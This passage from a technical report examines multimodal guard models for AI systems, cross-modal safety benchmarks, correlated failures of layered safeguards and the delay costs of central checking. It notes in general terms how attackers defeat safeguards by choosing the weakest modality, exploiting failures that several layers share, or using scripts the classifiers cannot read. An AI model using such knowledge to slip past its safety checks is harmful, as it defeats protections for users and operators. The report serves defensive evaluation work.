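OpenAI's *omni-moderation* does not support audio or video, and its limits on images are easier to overlook. According to *OpenAI Moderation API* (2026), a developer's blog post, seven categories apply only to text. A course page also titled *OpenAI Moderation API* reproduces OpenAI's guide and adds that a request containing only an image gets a score of 0 in those categories. An application that compares scores with a threshold would treat the image as harmless, although the service never checked it for hate or harassment. OpenAI offers approved organizations a separate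 image classifier for one of the seven categories, sexual content involving minors.

Bedrock uses the same six categories to filter text and images, which AWS presents as a way to protect both consistently. However, AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* describes the image filters as generally available in only four regions and in preview elsewhere, so coverage can depend on where a company runs its models. The filters could also be more accurate for one modality than the other, even though the categories are the same.

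### How two omni-modal guards work

OmniGuard (December 2025) and GuardReasoner-Omni (February 2026) both fine-tune Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, in versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The base model could already process all four modalities, so the training mainly had to teach it which content breaks a policy.

OmniGuard trains Qwen2.5-Omni to label content as safe or unsafe and explain why. It uses more than 210,000 examples with known labels. A larger "teacher" model saw each example with its label and wrote the explanation, with one teacher for text, another for images and video, and a third for sound. Most of the examples, about 149,000, were text. Only 24,000 were audio clips, 15,000 were images, and 2,240 combined text with an image.

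Training OmniGuard on explanations as well as labels raised its F1 by about 0.01 to 0.02 in each modality, compared with training on labels alone. The explanations helped more on requests that paired text with video or sound. On those, training on labels alone made the model less accurate than it had been before any safety training, while adding explanations made it more accurate. OmniGuard gives its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation may not be how it reaches the verdict.

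GuardReasoner-Omni writes out its reasoning before giving two verdicts, one on the user's request and one on the protected model's answer. Zhu and colleagues trained it on 181,000 examples with step-by-step reasoning from teacher models. A judge model checked the reasoning in each example for gaps and contradictions, and the teacher corrected any problems.

Zhu and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. They first had the guard answer each training example eight times and kept only the examples it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. For each of these, the guard wrote another group of eight answers. Training made answers with above-average rewards for their group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The reward for an answer in the correct format was

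*R* = *A* − *P*

where *A* is 0.5 for each correct verdict and *P* is a penalty for length. The penalty applies only if both verdicts are correct and the answer is longer than 250 tokens:

*P* = 0.4 × tanh[(*L* − 250) / 250]

where *L* is the number of tokens. A correct answer of 500 tokens has a penalty of about 0.30 and a reward of 0.70. Since the penalty never reaches 0.4, an answer with two correct verdicts always earns more than 0.6, while one with a single correct verdict earns 0.5. The guard therefore can't increase its reward by sacrificing a correct verdict for a shorter answer.

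Reinforcement learning improved the 7-billion-parameter guard's overall F1 on requests only slightly, from 0.854 to 0.864. It also shortened the average answer from 280 tokens to 177, which matters more for delay than for accuracy.

### Comparisons with specialist guards

The table compares the larger version of each omni-modal guard with guards that handle fewer modalities. The last three rows are video tests.

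| Test | Measure | Omni-modal guard | Narrower guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine text collections | F1 | GuardReasoner-Omni: 0.820 | Qwen3Guard 4B: 0.843 |
| Five image collections | F1 | GuardReasoner-Omni: 0.924 | Llama Guard 4: 0.388 |
| LlavaGuard images | F1 | OmniGuard: 0.735 | LlavaGuard: 0.796 |
| UCF-Crime | Accuracy | GuardReasoner-Omni: 89.7% | SafeWatch: 96.4% |
| XD-Violence | Accuracy | GuardReasoner-Omni: 94.9% | SafeWatch: 93.8% |
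| FVC | Accuracy | GuardReasoner-Omni: 57.4% | SafeWatch: 79.8% |

On text, the omni-modal guard scored slightly below Qwen3Guard, which specializes in text. The omni-modal guard's smaller version came closer, with 0.838 to Qwen3Guard's 0.843. Qwen3Guard sorts requests into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its score falls to 0.764 if controversial requests count as unsafe instead of safe. How controversial requests were counted therefore affected the score more than whether the guard specialized in text.

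GuardReasoner-Omni's large lead on images is less impressive than it looks. Zhu and colleagues weighted the average by collection size, and nearly half of the examples came from SPA-VL, which also supplied some of the guard's training data. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 0.996 on SPA-VL, but between 0.711 and 0.817 on the three collections of images without text. GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier guard for text and images, beat it on one of those three and averaged 0.761 over all five collections, so it is a tougher comparison than Llama Guard 4.

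Llama Guard 4 was built for text and for prompts that mix text and images, and it did very badly on images alone. *OmniGuard* reports a similar problem with the earlier Llama Guard 3 Vision, which labelled every image safe. In one collection, three-quarters of the images were harmless, so the model had an accuracy of 75%, but its F1 score was zero because it caught none of the harmful images.

HoliSafe, a collection that pairs text with images, provides better evidence for the omni-modal guard because it was not among GuardReasoner-Omni's training sources. The guard scored 0.926 on it, compared with 0.744 for GuardReasoner-VL, so its advantage on images does not come entirely from being tested on sources it was trained on.

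The video results are less favourable. GuardReasoner-Omni scored fairly close to SafeWatch or slightly above it on UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, which both supplied some of its training data. It fell far behind on FVC, a collection of verified or debunked user-made videos that was not used in training. Its accuracy and its F1 of 0.691 on FVC imply 160 correct verdicts on 279 videos, 133 on harmful videos and only 27 on harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues could not compare F1 scores because SafeWatch is closed-source and only its accuracy figures are available.

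### Familiar test material

Both guards were tested by their own developers, often on datasets that had also supplied training data. Such datasets account for 10 of OmniGuard's 12 single-modality tests and 12 of GuardReasoner-Omni's 24 tests on requests. Even if the test examples differ from the training examples, they share subjects and labelling rules, which favours a guard trained on the same dataset.

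OmniGuard's text results suggest that a guard's lead can depend on having trained on the collections used to test it. Across five collections, its larger version had an average F1 of 0.772, compared with 0.660 for Llama Guard 3. OmniGuard had trained on all of them except a moderation test from OpenAI, where it scored 0.811 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.816. One collection isn't enough to establish that training explains the lead.

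OmniGuard's image scores are also in doubt because its data table lists identical training and test counts for each of three image collections (8,109, 1,999 and 4,571). Zhu and colleagues used 2,037, 1,000 and 570 test images from collections with the same names. The matching numbers may be an error in the table, but if OmniGuard's developers tested it on its training images, its scores are weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

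Ranking the two guards is also unreliable because their test sets differ. For example, OmniGuard's test used 1,945 recordings from MuTox, a speech dataset, while GuardReasoner-Omni's used 1,148.

### The weakness in speech

Both guards did poorly on MuTox, a collection of toxic and harmless speech. The larger OmniGuard had an F1 of 0.437 and the larger GuardReasoner-Omni had 0.454, although both had trained on other recordings from the same collection. OmniGuard's accuracy was 75.4%, but most of its correct verdicts were on harmless recordings. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it correctly flagged about 185 toxic recordings and made about 480 mistakes.

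Averages can hide this weakness. GuardReasoner-Omni averaged an F1 of 0.860 on audio because it scored almost perfectly on three other collections. OmniGuard also scored 0.878 on written prompts that its developers had converted into synthetic speech. Synthetic speech may not represent real use, as OpenAI warned about its own voice tests.

The tests don't establish why MuTox is so difficult. The guards may fail to interpret tone or context, or the collection's labels may follow a different definition of harm from the guards'. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, scored only 0.387, so the problem isn't specific to omni-modal guards. Neither set of tests compared the guards with a defence designed for speech, such as transcribing the recording and checking the transcript with a good text guard, so it is unclear whether a company would do better on such recordings with a separate defence.

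A fair test of equal protection would use the same content in each modality. GuardReasoner-Omni's results may include such a test. Aegis 2.0, a text collection, and Nemotron, an audio collection, each have 1,928 requests and 813 answers, which suggests that Nemotron is a spoken version of Aegis. On the requests, GuardReasoner-Omni's F1 was 0.865 for text and 0.803 for audio, while Qwen3-Omni, a general model, scored 0.803 for text and 0.824 for audio. If the collections do match, speech was not inherently harder to judge, and the guard's training helped it more with written requests than with spoken ones.

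OmniGuard was tested on a text collection and on synthetic speech made from it, but the two sets of scores don't measure the effect of changing the modality, because the tests can't have used the same labels. The published scores imply that fewer than 400 of the 1,756 typed examples were harmful, compared with more than 650 of the 1,756 spoken ones.

### Training without one modality

If safety training in one modality carries over to others, a company could add a rule using text examples and expect the guard to apply it to speech and pictures. OmniGuard tested this by leaving one modality out of the safety training at a time. The table gives F1 scores with and without the tested modality in the training.

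| Modality tested | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.881 | 0.847 |
| Image | 0.783 | 0.768 |
| Video | 0.789 | 0.766 |
| Audio | 0.646 | 0.651 |

Leaving out text reduced F1 the most, but only by 0.034. The paper gives averages of 0.818 and 0.794, which match the first three rows and exclude audio. Including audio lowers them to 0.775 and 0.758. The two averages are close either way, but the higher figures make the guard's performance look more even across modalities than it is.

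Surprisingly, the guard did slightly better on audio without audio training. The developers attribute this to the synthetic speech test, where a guard trained on audio but not on text did worse and lowered the average for guards with audio training. Text examples thus helped the guard recognize harmful content in speech, as one would hope if it processes the meaning of typed and spoken words similarly.

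This is good evidence that knowledge of harmful language can transfer. It is weaker evidence about harm that depends on tone or background noise, which text examples can't teach. The base model had also learned to process all four modalities before the safety training, so the experiment does not show that a guard can handle a new modality without training.

### The same request in 24 forms

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested consistency more systematically. They expressed each of 972 harmful requests in 24 parallel forms, giving 23,328 cases. Four forms use a single modality, eight pair text with one other, and twelve combine text and sound with an image or video. They tested 11 models that accept all these inputs, rather than the guards that would protect them, so the results do not measure how well any guard works.

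A model that fails to understand a request may give a harmless answer by accident. Pan and colleagues therefore asked each model to describe its input and counted only the cases it had understood. Five language models voted on whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had refused, and people decided the close votes. In a sample of 500 answers, the automated verdict on harm matched the human reviewers' verdict 89.6% of the time.

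The researchers calculated a safety score for each form:

safety = (1 − *h*)(1 + 0.5*r*) / 1.5

Here *h* is the share of understood requests that got a harmful answer, and *r* is the share the model refused. A model that gave no harmful answers and refused every request would score 1, while one that gave harmful answers to 20% and refused 60% would score 0.69.

The consistency score measures how much the 24 safety scores vary:

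consistency = *e*^(−5σ)

where σ is their standard deviation. If a model is equally safe in every form, σ is 0 and consistency is 1. A standard deviation of 0.04 gives a consistency of 0.82, and one of 0.17 gives 0.43.

The table shows results for six of the models. The first four columns are safety scores.

| Model | One modality | Two modalities | Three modalities | All 24 forms | Consistency |
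|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

Only the first three models scored above 0.6 on both overall safety and consistency. All 11 models were less safe with three modalities than with one. VITA-1.5 had one of the best single-modality scores, so a test that never combined modalities would have missed its main weakness.

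Consistency is not valuable by itself. Unified-IO 2 was the most consistent model because it was unsafe in every form. The benchmark also contains no harmless requests, so a model could get a perfect score for both safety and consistency by refusing everything.

Models with the same average safety score can differ in their lowest score for any one form. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had the same average, but their lowest scores were 0.71 and 0.60, respectively. Someone who could try all 24 forms would have a better chance against Gemini 3 Pro.

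The same method could be used to measure a guard by replacing the safety score with the share of harmful requests the guard blocks in each form. If a guard blocked 95% in 23 forms and 45% in the other one, its average would be about 93%, but its consistency would be only 0.61. The test would also need harmless requests in all 24 forms.

### Uneven gains from safety training

Pan and colleagues also trained MiniCPM-o 2.6 further to try to make it safer, and measured how much of the gap between its original safety score and a perfect score this closed. Training on one text-only dataset closed 48% of the gap for text requests, 37% for text with speech, and about 25% for text with an image. Training on one dataset of images and text closed 69% of the gap for text with an image, but 51% when the request also included speech.

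These results are less encouraging than OmniGuard's experiment, in which leaving out a modality made little difference. The two don't directly contradict each other, because OmniGuard still trained on three modalities when it left out the fourth, and it learned to label content, while MiniCPM-o had to learn to answer safely. But Pan and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that a rule learned from text will work equally well in every modality.

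Converting the training examples into the same modalities as the test gave somewhat better safety scores than using the original examples, but the training still closed the smallest share of the gap for requests that combined text, an image and speech. A model trained on the same amount of data for every combination of modalities may therefore not be equally safe on all of them.

### Judging whole situations

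*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a task closer to a guard's. Each model received an image, a sound clip and a written remark, and had to decide whether the situation was safe. The 1,196 scenarios came in safe and unsafe versions that differed in only one or two details, so a model could not do well by reacting to a single alarming feature.

Qwen2.5-Omni 3B had the best average accuracy, at 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 7-billion-parameter version reached only 55.2%. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni were both built on these models. The guards' safety training may have made them more accurate, but Luong and colleagues did not test either guard.

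Accuracy also varied by type of harm. For physical harm, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B correctly identified 92.6% of safe scenarios and 69.3% of unsafe ones. For social harm, such as exclusion or exploitation, it identified 82.6% of safe scenarios but only 22.6% of unsafe ones. A guard could therefore treat pictures and text equally for one type of harm and very differently for another.

The tested models became more accurate when the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions. The researchers had generated the images from these descriptions, so the text may have made the important details more obvious. Replacing the sound with a description made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni 7B more accurate, but made the smaller Qwen model less accurate.

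However, images are not always the weak point. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent difference across 16 models between harmful instructions given as text and the same instructions given as images. An operator therefore has to test its own guard with matched harmful and harmless examples in every modality it accepts.

If the guard is weak on speech, the gateway can send recordings to a second detector as well. It could also apply a lower threshold to speech, though this would block more harmless recordings. A threshold requires a score, and both omni-modal guards normally return a label, so the operator would need access to the probability the guard assigns to "unsafe".

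## Do separate defences fail independently?

A second speech detector helps only if it catches recordings that the first one misses. Similarly, a broader claim for distributed defences is that they resist attack better because no single flaw can defeat them all. This depends on whether the defences examine the same content and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Layers and doors

Two detectors that examine the same photo in turn are layered defences. A forbidden photo gets through only if both miss it, so if their errors are independent, the combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. A text filter, an image classifier and an audio classifier each check a different kind of input, so someone who gets past the audio classifier doesn't have to get past the other two.

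Suppose the text filter misses 2% of harmful content, the image classifier 5% and the audio classifier 20%. An attacker who can choose the modality will choose audio and get through 20% of the time. The product of the three rates, 0.02%, would apply only if the attacker had to get the same content past all three. A single guard that misses 6% in every modality would be much safer against this attacker, but it would miss three times as many text-only threats as the text filter.

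The better design therefore depends on who sends the harmful requests. If 90% arrive as text, 8% as images and 2% as speech, the separate defences miss

0.90 × 2% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 20% = 2.6%

which is less than half the single guard's 6%. But if about a fifth of the senders discover the weakness and switch to speech, the separate defences lose their advantage.

Suppose each of four separate defences has a 10% chance of a serious flaw at any given time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has a flaw is 34%, and the chance that all four do is 0.01%. A single central defence would have a flaw only 10% of the time, but that flaw may affect every modality. Separate defences therefore limit the harm from accidents by making a total failure much less likely, but an attacker who needs only one flawed defence will find one more often.

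Attackers can't always choose which check they face. Someone who wants a forbidden image has to get it past the check on finished images, whatever form the request took, so that check and the check on the request act as layers. In OpenAI's test of its image service, described earlier, 27 of the 685 forbidden images got past both checks. Independent errors would have let through about 20, so the two checks were fairly close to independent.

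A detector counts as a layer only for content it can read. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with assumed figures for three layers: the model's own refusals, an input classifier and an output filter. Together they let through 6% of attacks typed by a user but 42% of those in a retrieved document, because the input classifier doesn't examine the document. Similarly, a company with three text filters and one image classifier has only one layer against a forbidden photo.

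### Misses with a common cause

Three layers that each miss 10% of harmful content together let through 0.1% if their errors are independent. Engineers have long known that such calculations can greatly underestimate the risk. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen define common cause failures as several failures with one shared cause, and warn that they can undo the benefit of redundancy. They trace the first guidance on modelling these failures to a 1975 nuclear safety study.

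The simplest model uses one number, the beta factor (*β*), which is the share of each layer's misses that have a common cause. The model assumes that this cause defeats every layer at once and that the remaining misses are independent. For *n* layers that each have a miss rate of *p*, the share of harmful content that gets past all of them is approximately

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]^*n*

If a fifth of the misses have a common cause, *β* is 0.2. With three layers that each miss 10%, the result is

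0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1%, some twenty times the figure for independent layers. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so adding a fourth layer barely changes the result. Halving every layer's miss rate would reduce it to about 1%. Keeping the miss rates as they are but reducing *β* from 0.2 to 0.05 would reduce it to about 0.6%.

The model is crude because real layers have different miss rates, and a shared fault might defeat two of three layers but not the third. More detailed models give each combination of failed layers its own rate, but they need more data.

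The model also treats failures as chance events, which is a bigger problem for security. If an attacker finds the common cause, every request that exploits it gets past every layer, even if *β* is small in ordinary traffic. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard attack had a 0% success rate against layered safeguards on clearly harmful requests, but an attack designed for layered safeguards succeeded 71% of the time.

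### An experiment with 27 programs

The best-known test of independence comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

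Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening object. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the researchers' statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

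About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. The shared faults did not come from the specification. They also occurred despite differences in training, since all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared at both universities.

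Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. Testing may also remove unusual faults and leave the common ones. Something similar could happen with guard models if their developers all test on the same public collections and fix only the errors those tests reveal.

The experiment used one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming disputed it, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. They claimed only that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than predicted by a calculation that assumes independent failures, not that multiple versions are useless.

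### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have more in common than those students did, because many learn from overlapping data and some are built from the same model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models answering a different set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

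Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on more of their mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A company that buys the two best guards on the market may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

A Llama model that accepts images and a related text-only Llama model gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. If a company built its image guard on the first and its text guard on the second, both guards might misjudge the same words in the same way, even if different teams ran them.

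These figures don't translate directly into joint miss rates. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two guards that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" will always give the same answer when both miss a harmful request. The important number for layered defences is how often both guards are wrong on the same request.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows more clearly how shared errors affect combined decisions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Blocking whenever any defence raises a flag would preserve a correct flag from a single defence, but would cause the false alarms described earlier.

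An arbiter can't rely on confidence to detect shared mistakes either. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), groups of three models answered medical questions, and when they failed, they tended to fail together and with high confidence.

### Different mechanisms and different vendors

Tests of real guards suggest that using different kinds of guard matters more than using different suppliers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested guards that check actions an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the guards should have blocked. Four of the guards were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text.

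Two judges, both Claude models from Anthropic, each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a *β* of about 0.46. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

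Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two Claude judges, *n* is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent layer would have. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, every pair of judges was worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules combined with any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

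Using judges from different vendors made little difference to how much their misses overlapped. A DeepSeek judge's misses overlapped with those of the Claude judges and an OpenAI judge about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other.

A check's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Yang extended the fixed rules to cover more cloud-computing actions, which reduced their miss rate by a fifth. But the extra rules caught no action that any group of three judges had missed.

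Independence is not enough if one of the checks misses too much. The rule layer missed 52.9% of a set of 87 harmful actions, mostly outside the subjects its rules covered, so it would let through about half of whatever its partner missed. On test scripts from another team, every check missed most cases, and the overlap between the rules' misses and a judge's was about midway between complete overlap and the level expected from independence. No attacker adapted to the checks in any of these tests. Yang concludes only that the main test detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, which is weaker than showing that they are independent.

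These actions were text, so the results don't measure how errors overlap between modalities. They do suggest that a company should pair a guard model with something that works differently. This could be fingerprint matching of known material for images, or the fixed list of permitted actions that Bhattarai and Vu propose for agents.

### Difficult requests and assembled layers

Detectors can share misses without sharing any parts, because some requests are harder for every detector. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied this with seven text safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. They use a formula for two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

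joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the layers' misses. If it is zero, the joint miss rate is the product of the two layers' miss rates. Yang's two Claude judges had a correlation of about 0.43, which raised their joint miss rate to 5.2%, from the 1.1% expected with no correlation. Unlike the beta-factor model, this formula works for layers with different miss rates, but it covers only two layers.

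Alotaibi and Ahmed ran attacks against each safeguard separately and compared which harmful requests succeeded. Excluding pairs with the guard model, the average correlation between safeguards' failures was 0.585. It fell to 0.171 after they adjusted for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model. Request difficulty therefore explained about 71% of the overlap, but only 34% in a repeat test using a model that refused more often. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted misses.

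If defences miss the same cases mostly because those cases are difficult, replacing one vendor's guard with another's won't remove the overlap. Giving the second layer more information might, because some difficult cases may be easier for a detector that also receives earlier turns of the conversation or the photo that accompanies a question.

The six safeguards other than the guard model also worked less well together than separate measurements had predicted. Attacks on the six combined succeeded 57% of the time, rather than the predicted 47%. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so combining them lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points instead of the predicted 18. With the guard model included, attacks succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference too small to be meaningful.

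The guard model and Vicuna together refused 26% of harmless requests. Adding the other safeguards raised this to 83%, compared with the 60% predicted from separate measurements. Some of the safeguards change the prompt before the model receives it, so the full system refused requests that it would have accepted with any one safeguard alone. Similar interactions could occur in a multimodal system that transcribes speech or cleans up images, which is a reason to test the whole system as well as its parts.

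### What separate defences share

A shared base model is the easiest common cause of failure to overlook, because the finished guards have different names and suppliers. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni, for example, share a base model and some training data, so using one as a backup for the other might add little protection. Google's ShieldGemma and the classifier that McKenzie and colleagues built also share a base model, Gemma 2 9B.

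The labels that define harm are another shared cause of failure. If every team trains its detector on examples that label threats to publish a home address as harmless, every detector will miss them. Separate policies reduce this risk because one team may notice what another left out, but the policies can also become inconsistent. If a company uses a single definition of harm to get the same verdict in every modality, any mistake in that definition will affect them all.

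Detectors can also fail together when none of them can interpret the language used. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of Telugu in an unfamiliar script, which neither the input classifier nor the output classifier can interpret. Adding a third classifier with the same limitation wouldn't help.

Text recognition creates a similar dependence between images and video. Suppose one component extracts the words from photos, screenshots and video frames, and fails to read 4% of them. Adding more text classifiers after it can't reduce the miss rate for harmful words in those pictures below 4%. A second text-recognition program would help if it failed on different pictures, and a guard that examines the picture directly might help too. Shared configuration can also spread an outage between otherwise separate defences.

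An operator can check for shared failures by running all the detectors on the same harmful items and counting how many items every detector misses. The operator needs a separate count for items that only some detectors can process, or missing coverage will look like correlated error.

An operator can detect a large overlap with a few hundred items. With three layers that each miss 10% and a *β* of 0.2, the operator should expect about 11 joint misses in 560 items. Confirming near-independence takes far more items. If the true joint miss rate is 0.1%, the expected number in 560 items is about 0.6, so finding none is only weak evidence of near-independence. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 representative items without a single joint miss. The acceptable failure rate for life-critical software is far lower, and Butler and Finelli concluded in *The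 Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence for such software.

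## How much delay and load does a central check add?

Every extra layer of defence takes time and computing power. A central gateway runs these checks on all of a company's traffic, so it could become a bottleneck. That depends more on how the operator schedules the checks and how busy the servers are than on where the checks run.

### Checks in sequence and in parallel

Suppose checking the locked-out user's question takes 30 milliseconds (ms), her photo 120 ms and her voice note 200 ms. The checks take 350 ms if they run one after another, but only 200 ms, the time of the slowest, if they all start at once. A gateway can run checks in parallel as easily as separate defences can, so this saving doesn't favour either design. An arbiter that needs all three results has to wait for the slowest check, and if it then takes 100 ms to decide, the total is 300 ms.

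The average time for a check doesn't show how long the slowest ones take. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small text classifier with a median time of 41 ms, but the slowest 1% of requests took at least 326 ms. If a request needs three such checks in parallel, and their delays are independent, there is about a 3% chance that at least one will take at least 326 ms.

An operator can often hide the delay of an input check. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out that the check can run alongside the main model. If the model needs 400 ms to produce its first word, a 200 ms check that starts at the same time adds no delay. However, the operator then pays for the model's work on requests that it ends up blocking, and an agent might call a tool before the check finishes. Uber's *Persona Guardrail* avoids both problems by holding each request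 until it passes the check.

The delay from output checks is harder to hide, and it can depend far more on how much of the answer the gateway checks at a time than on which guard model the operator buys. A 500-token answer generated at 50 tokens a second takes ten seconds to finish. If the gateway holds back the whole answer until the end, the user waits more than ten seconds for the first word. If it checks 25 tokens at a time, she waits half a second plus the time of one check.

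### Waiting in line

A check also takes longer on a busy server, because requests have to wait their turn. The simplest model in queueing theory has one server and one line, with random arrivals and random checking times. The average time from arrival to verdict is

mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

A server that can check 100 requests a second takes 10 ms per request when it is nearly idle. At 80 arrivals a second, the mean time per request, including waiting, is 1/(100 − 80) seconds, or 50 ms. At 95 it is 200 ms, so a 19% rise in traffic quadruples the delay. Above 100, the queue keeps growing. At 110 arrivals a second, about 600 requests are waiting after a minute, and a new one waits six seconds.

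Sharing servers can reduce waiting. Suppose ten applications each have their own server of this kind, and each server receives 80 requests a second. The mean time is 50 ms for each application. If the same ten servers take requests from one shared line, the mean time falls to about 12 ms by the standard extension of the formula, because no server sits idle while requests wait for another. A central service is therefore faster than separate ones with the same hardware when the requests are similar.

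Requests of very different lengths can reverse this advantage. Suppose one server receives ten text requests a second, which take 30 ms each, and one video every five seconds, which takes two seconds. It is busy 70% of the time. If the checking times are fixed, the mean wait before a check starts is

mean wait = ½ × (*a*₁*s*₁² + *a*₂*s*₂²) / (1 − *u*)

where *a* is the number of arrivals per second of each kind, *s* is the checking time in seconds and *u* is the share of time that the server is busy. The result is 1.35 seconds, so a text request waits 45 times as long as its own check takes. Videos make up only 2% of the requests, but the formula squares the checking time, so they cause nearly all of the delay.

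The table shows how different arrangements change the wait for text.

| Arrangement | Mean wait for a text request |
|---|---|
| One line, in order of arrival | 1,350 ms |
| Text goes first, but can't interrupt a video check | 580 ms |
| Text goes first, and video checks pause every 100 ms | 35 ms |
| Text has its own server | 6 ms |

Giving text priority helps less than one might expect, because a text request often arrives while a video check is under way. Giving text its own server works best but requires a second machine. All four arrangements can enforce the same version of the same policy, so a company can keep videos from delaying text without giving up a common policy. It can also run the same omni-modal guard on both servers.

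Sending large files to a distant gateway adds a delay that scheduling can't remove. A 50-megabyte video takes 0.4 seconds to cross a one-gigabit-per-second link, so a company has reason to run a copy of the guard near where it stores its videos.

### Measured delays and costs

Kumar and colleagues timed 22 guard set-ups on text in 2025. The table gives average times in seconds for some of them, on mostly harmless prompts and on attacks.

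| Guard | Mostly harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Llama Guard | 1.54 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with reasoning | 4.30 | 4.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, with reasoning | 7.88 | 8.59 |

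These models are now old, and the researchers' employer sells a competing service, which they timed at about 0.05 seconds. But the gap in speed between a dedicated moderation service and a large model that reasons is too wide for either fact to explain. Fast checks can also be inaccurate. On one collection of harmful requests, Kumar and colleagues measured a weighted F1 of only 0.01 for Azure's service.

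Artificial Analysis ran a more recent comparison of guard models. It worked with NVIDIA, which makes guard models, but says it conducted the analysis independently. It ran almost all the guards on the same class of hardware and timed each on 450 text prompts, one request at a time. This is a fair way to compare models, but it leaves out the time requests spend waiting in a queue. An operator who sizes a gateway from such figures will underestimate the delay at busy times.

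Small models can be cheap to run. Reini's *Decisions Are All You Need*, published by the data platform Snowflake, tested a general decision model with 1.9 billion parameters on that platform. The model isn't a guard, but like a guard, it chooses one answer from a short list. In October 2026 it took a median of 103 ms per decision. 1,000 decisions cost $0.024 with eight clients sending requests at once and $0.051 with a single client, because a server costs the same whether it is busy or idle. At the lower price, checking ten million requests and ten million answers a day would cost about $480 a day. The model got only 63 of the 111 hardest test items right, so an operator might need a more expensive model.

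The price difference also favours sharing, because a central service can keep its servers busier than fifty small services can. But requests wait longer on busier servers, so the operator can't have the lowest price and the shortest delay at once.

### What reasoning adds

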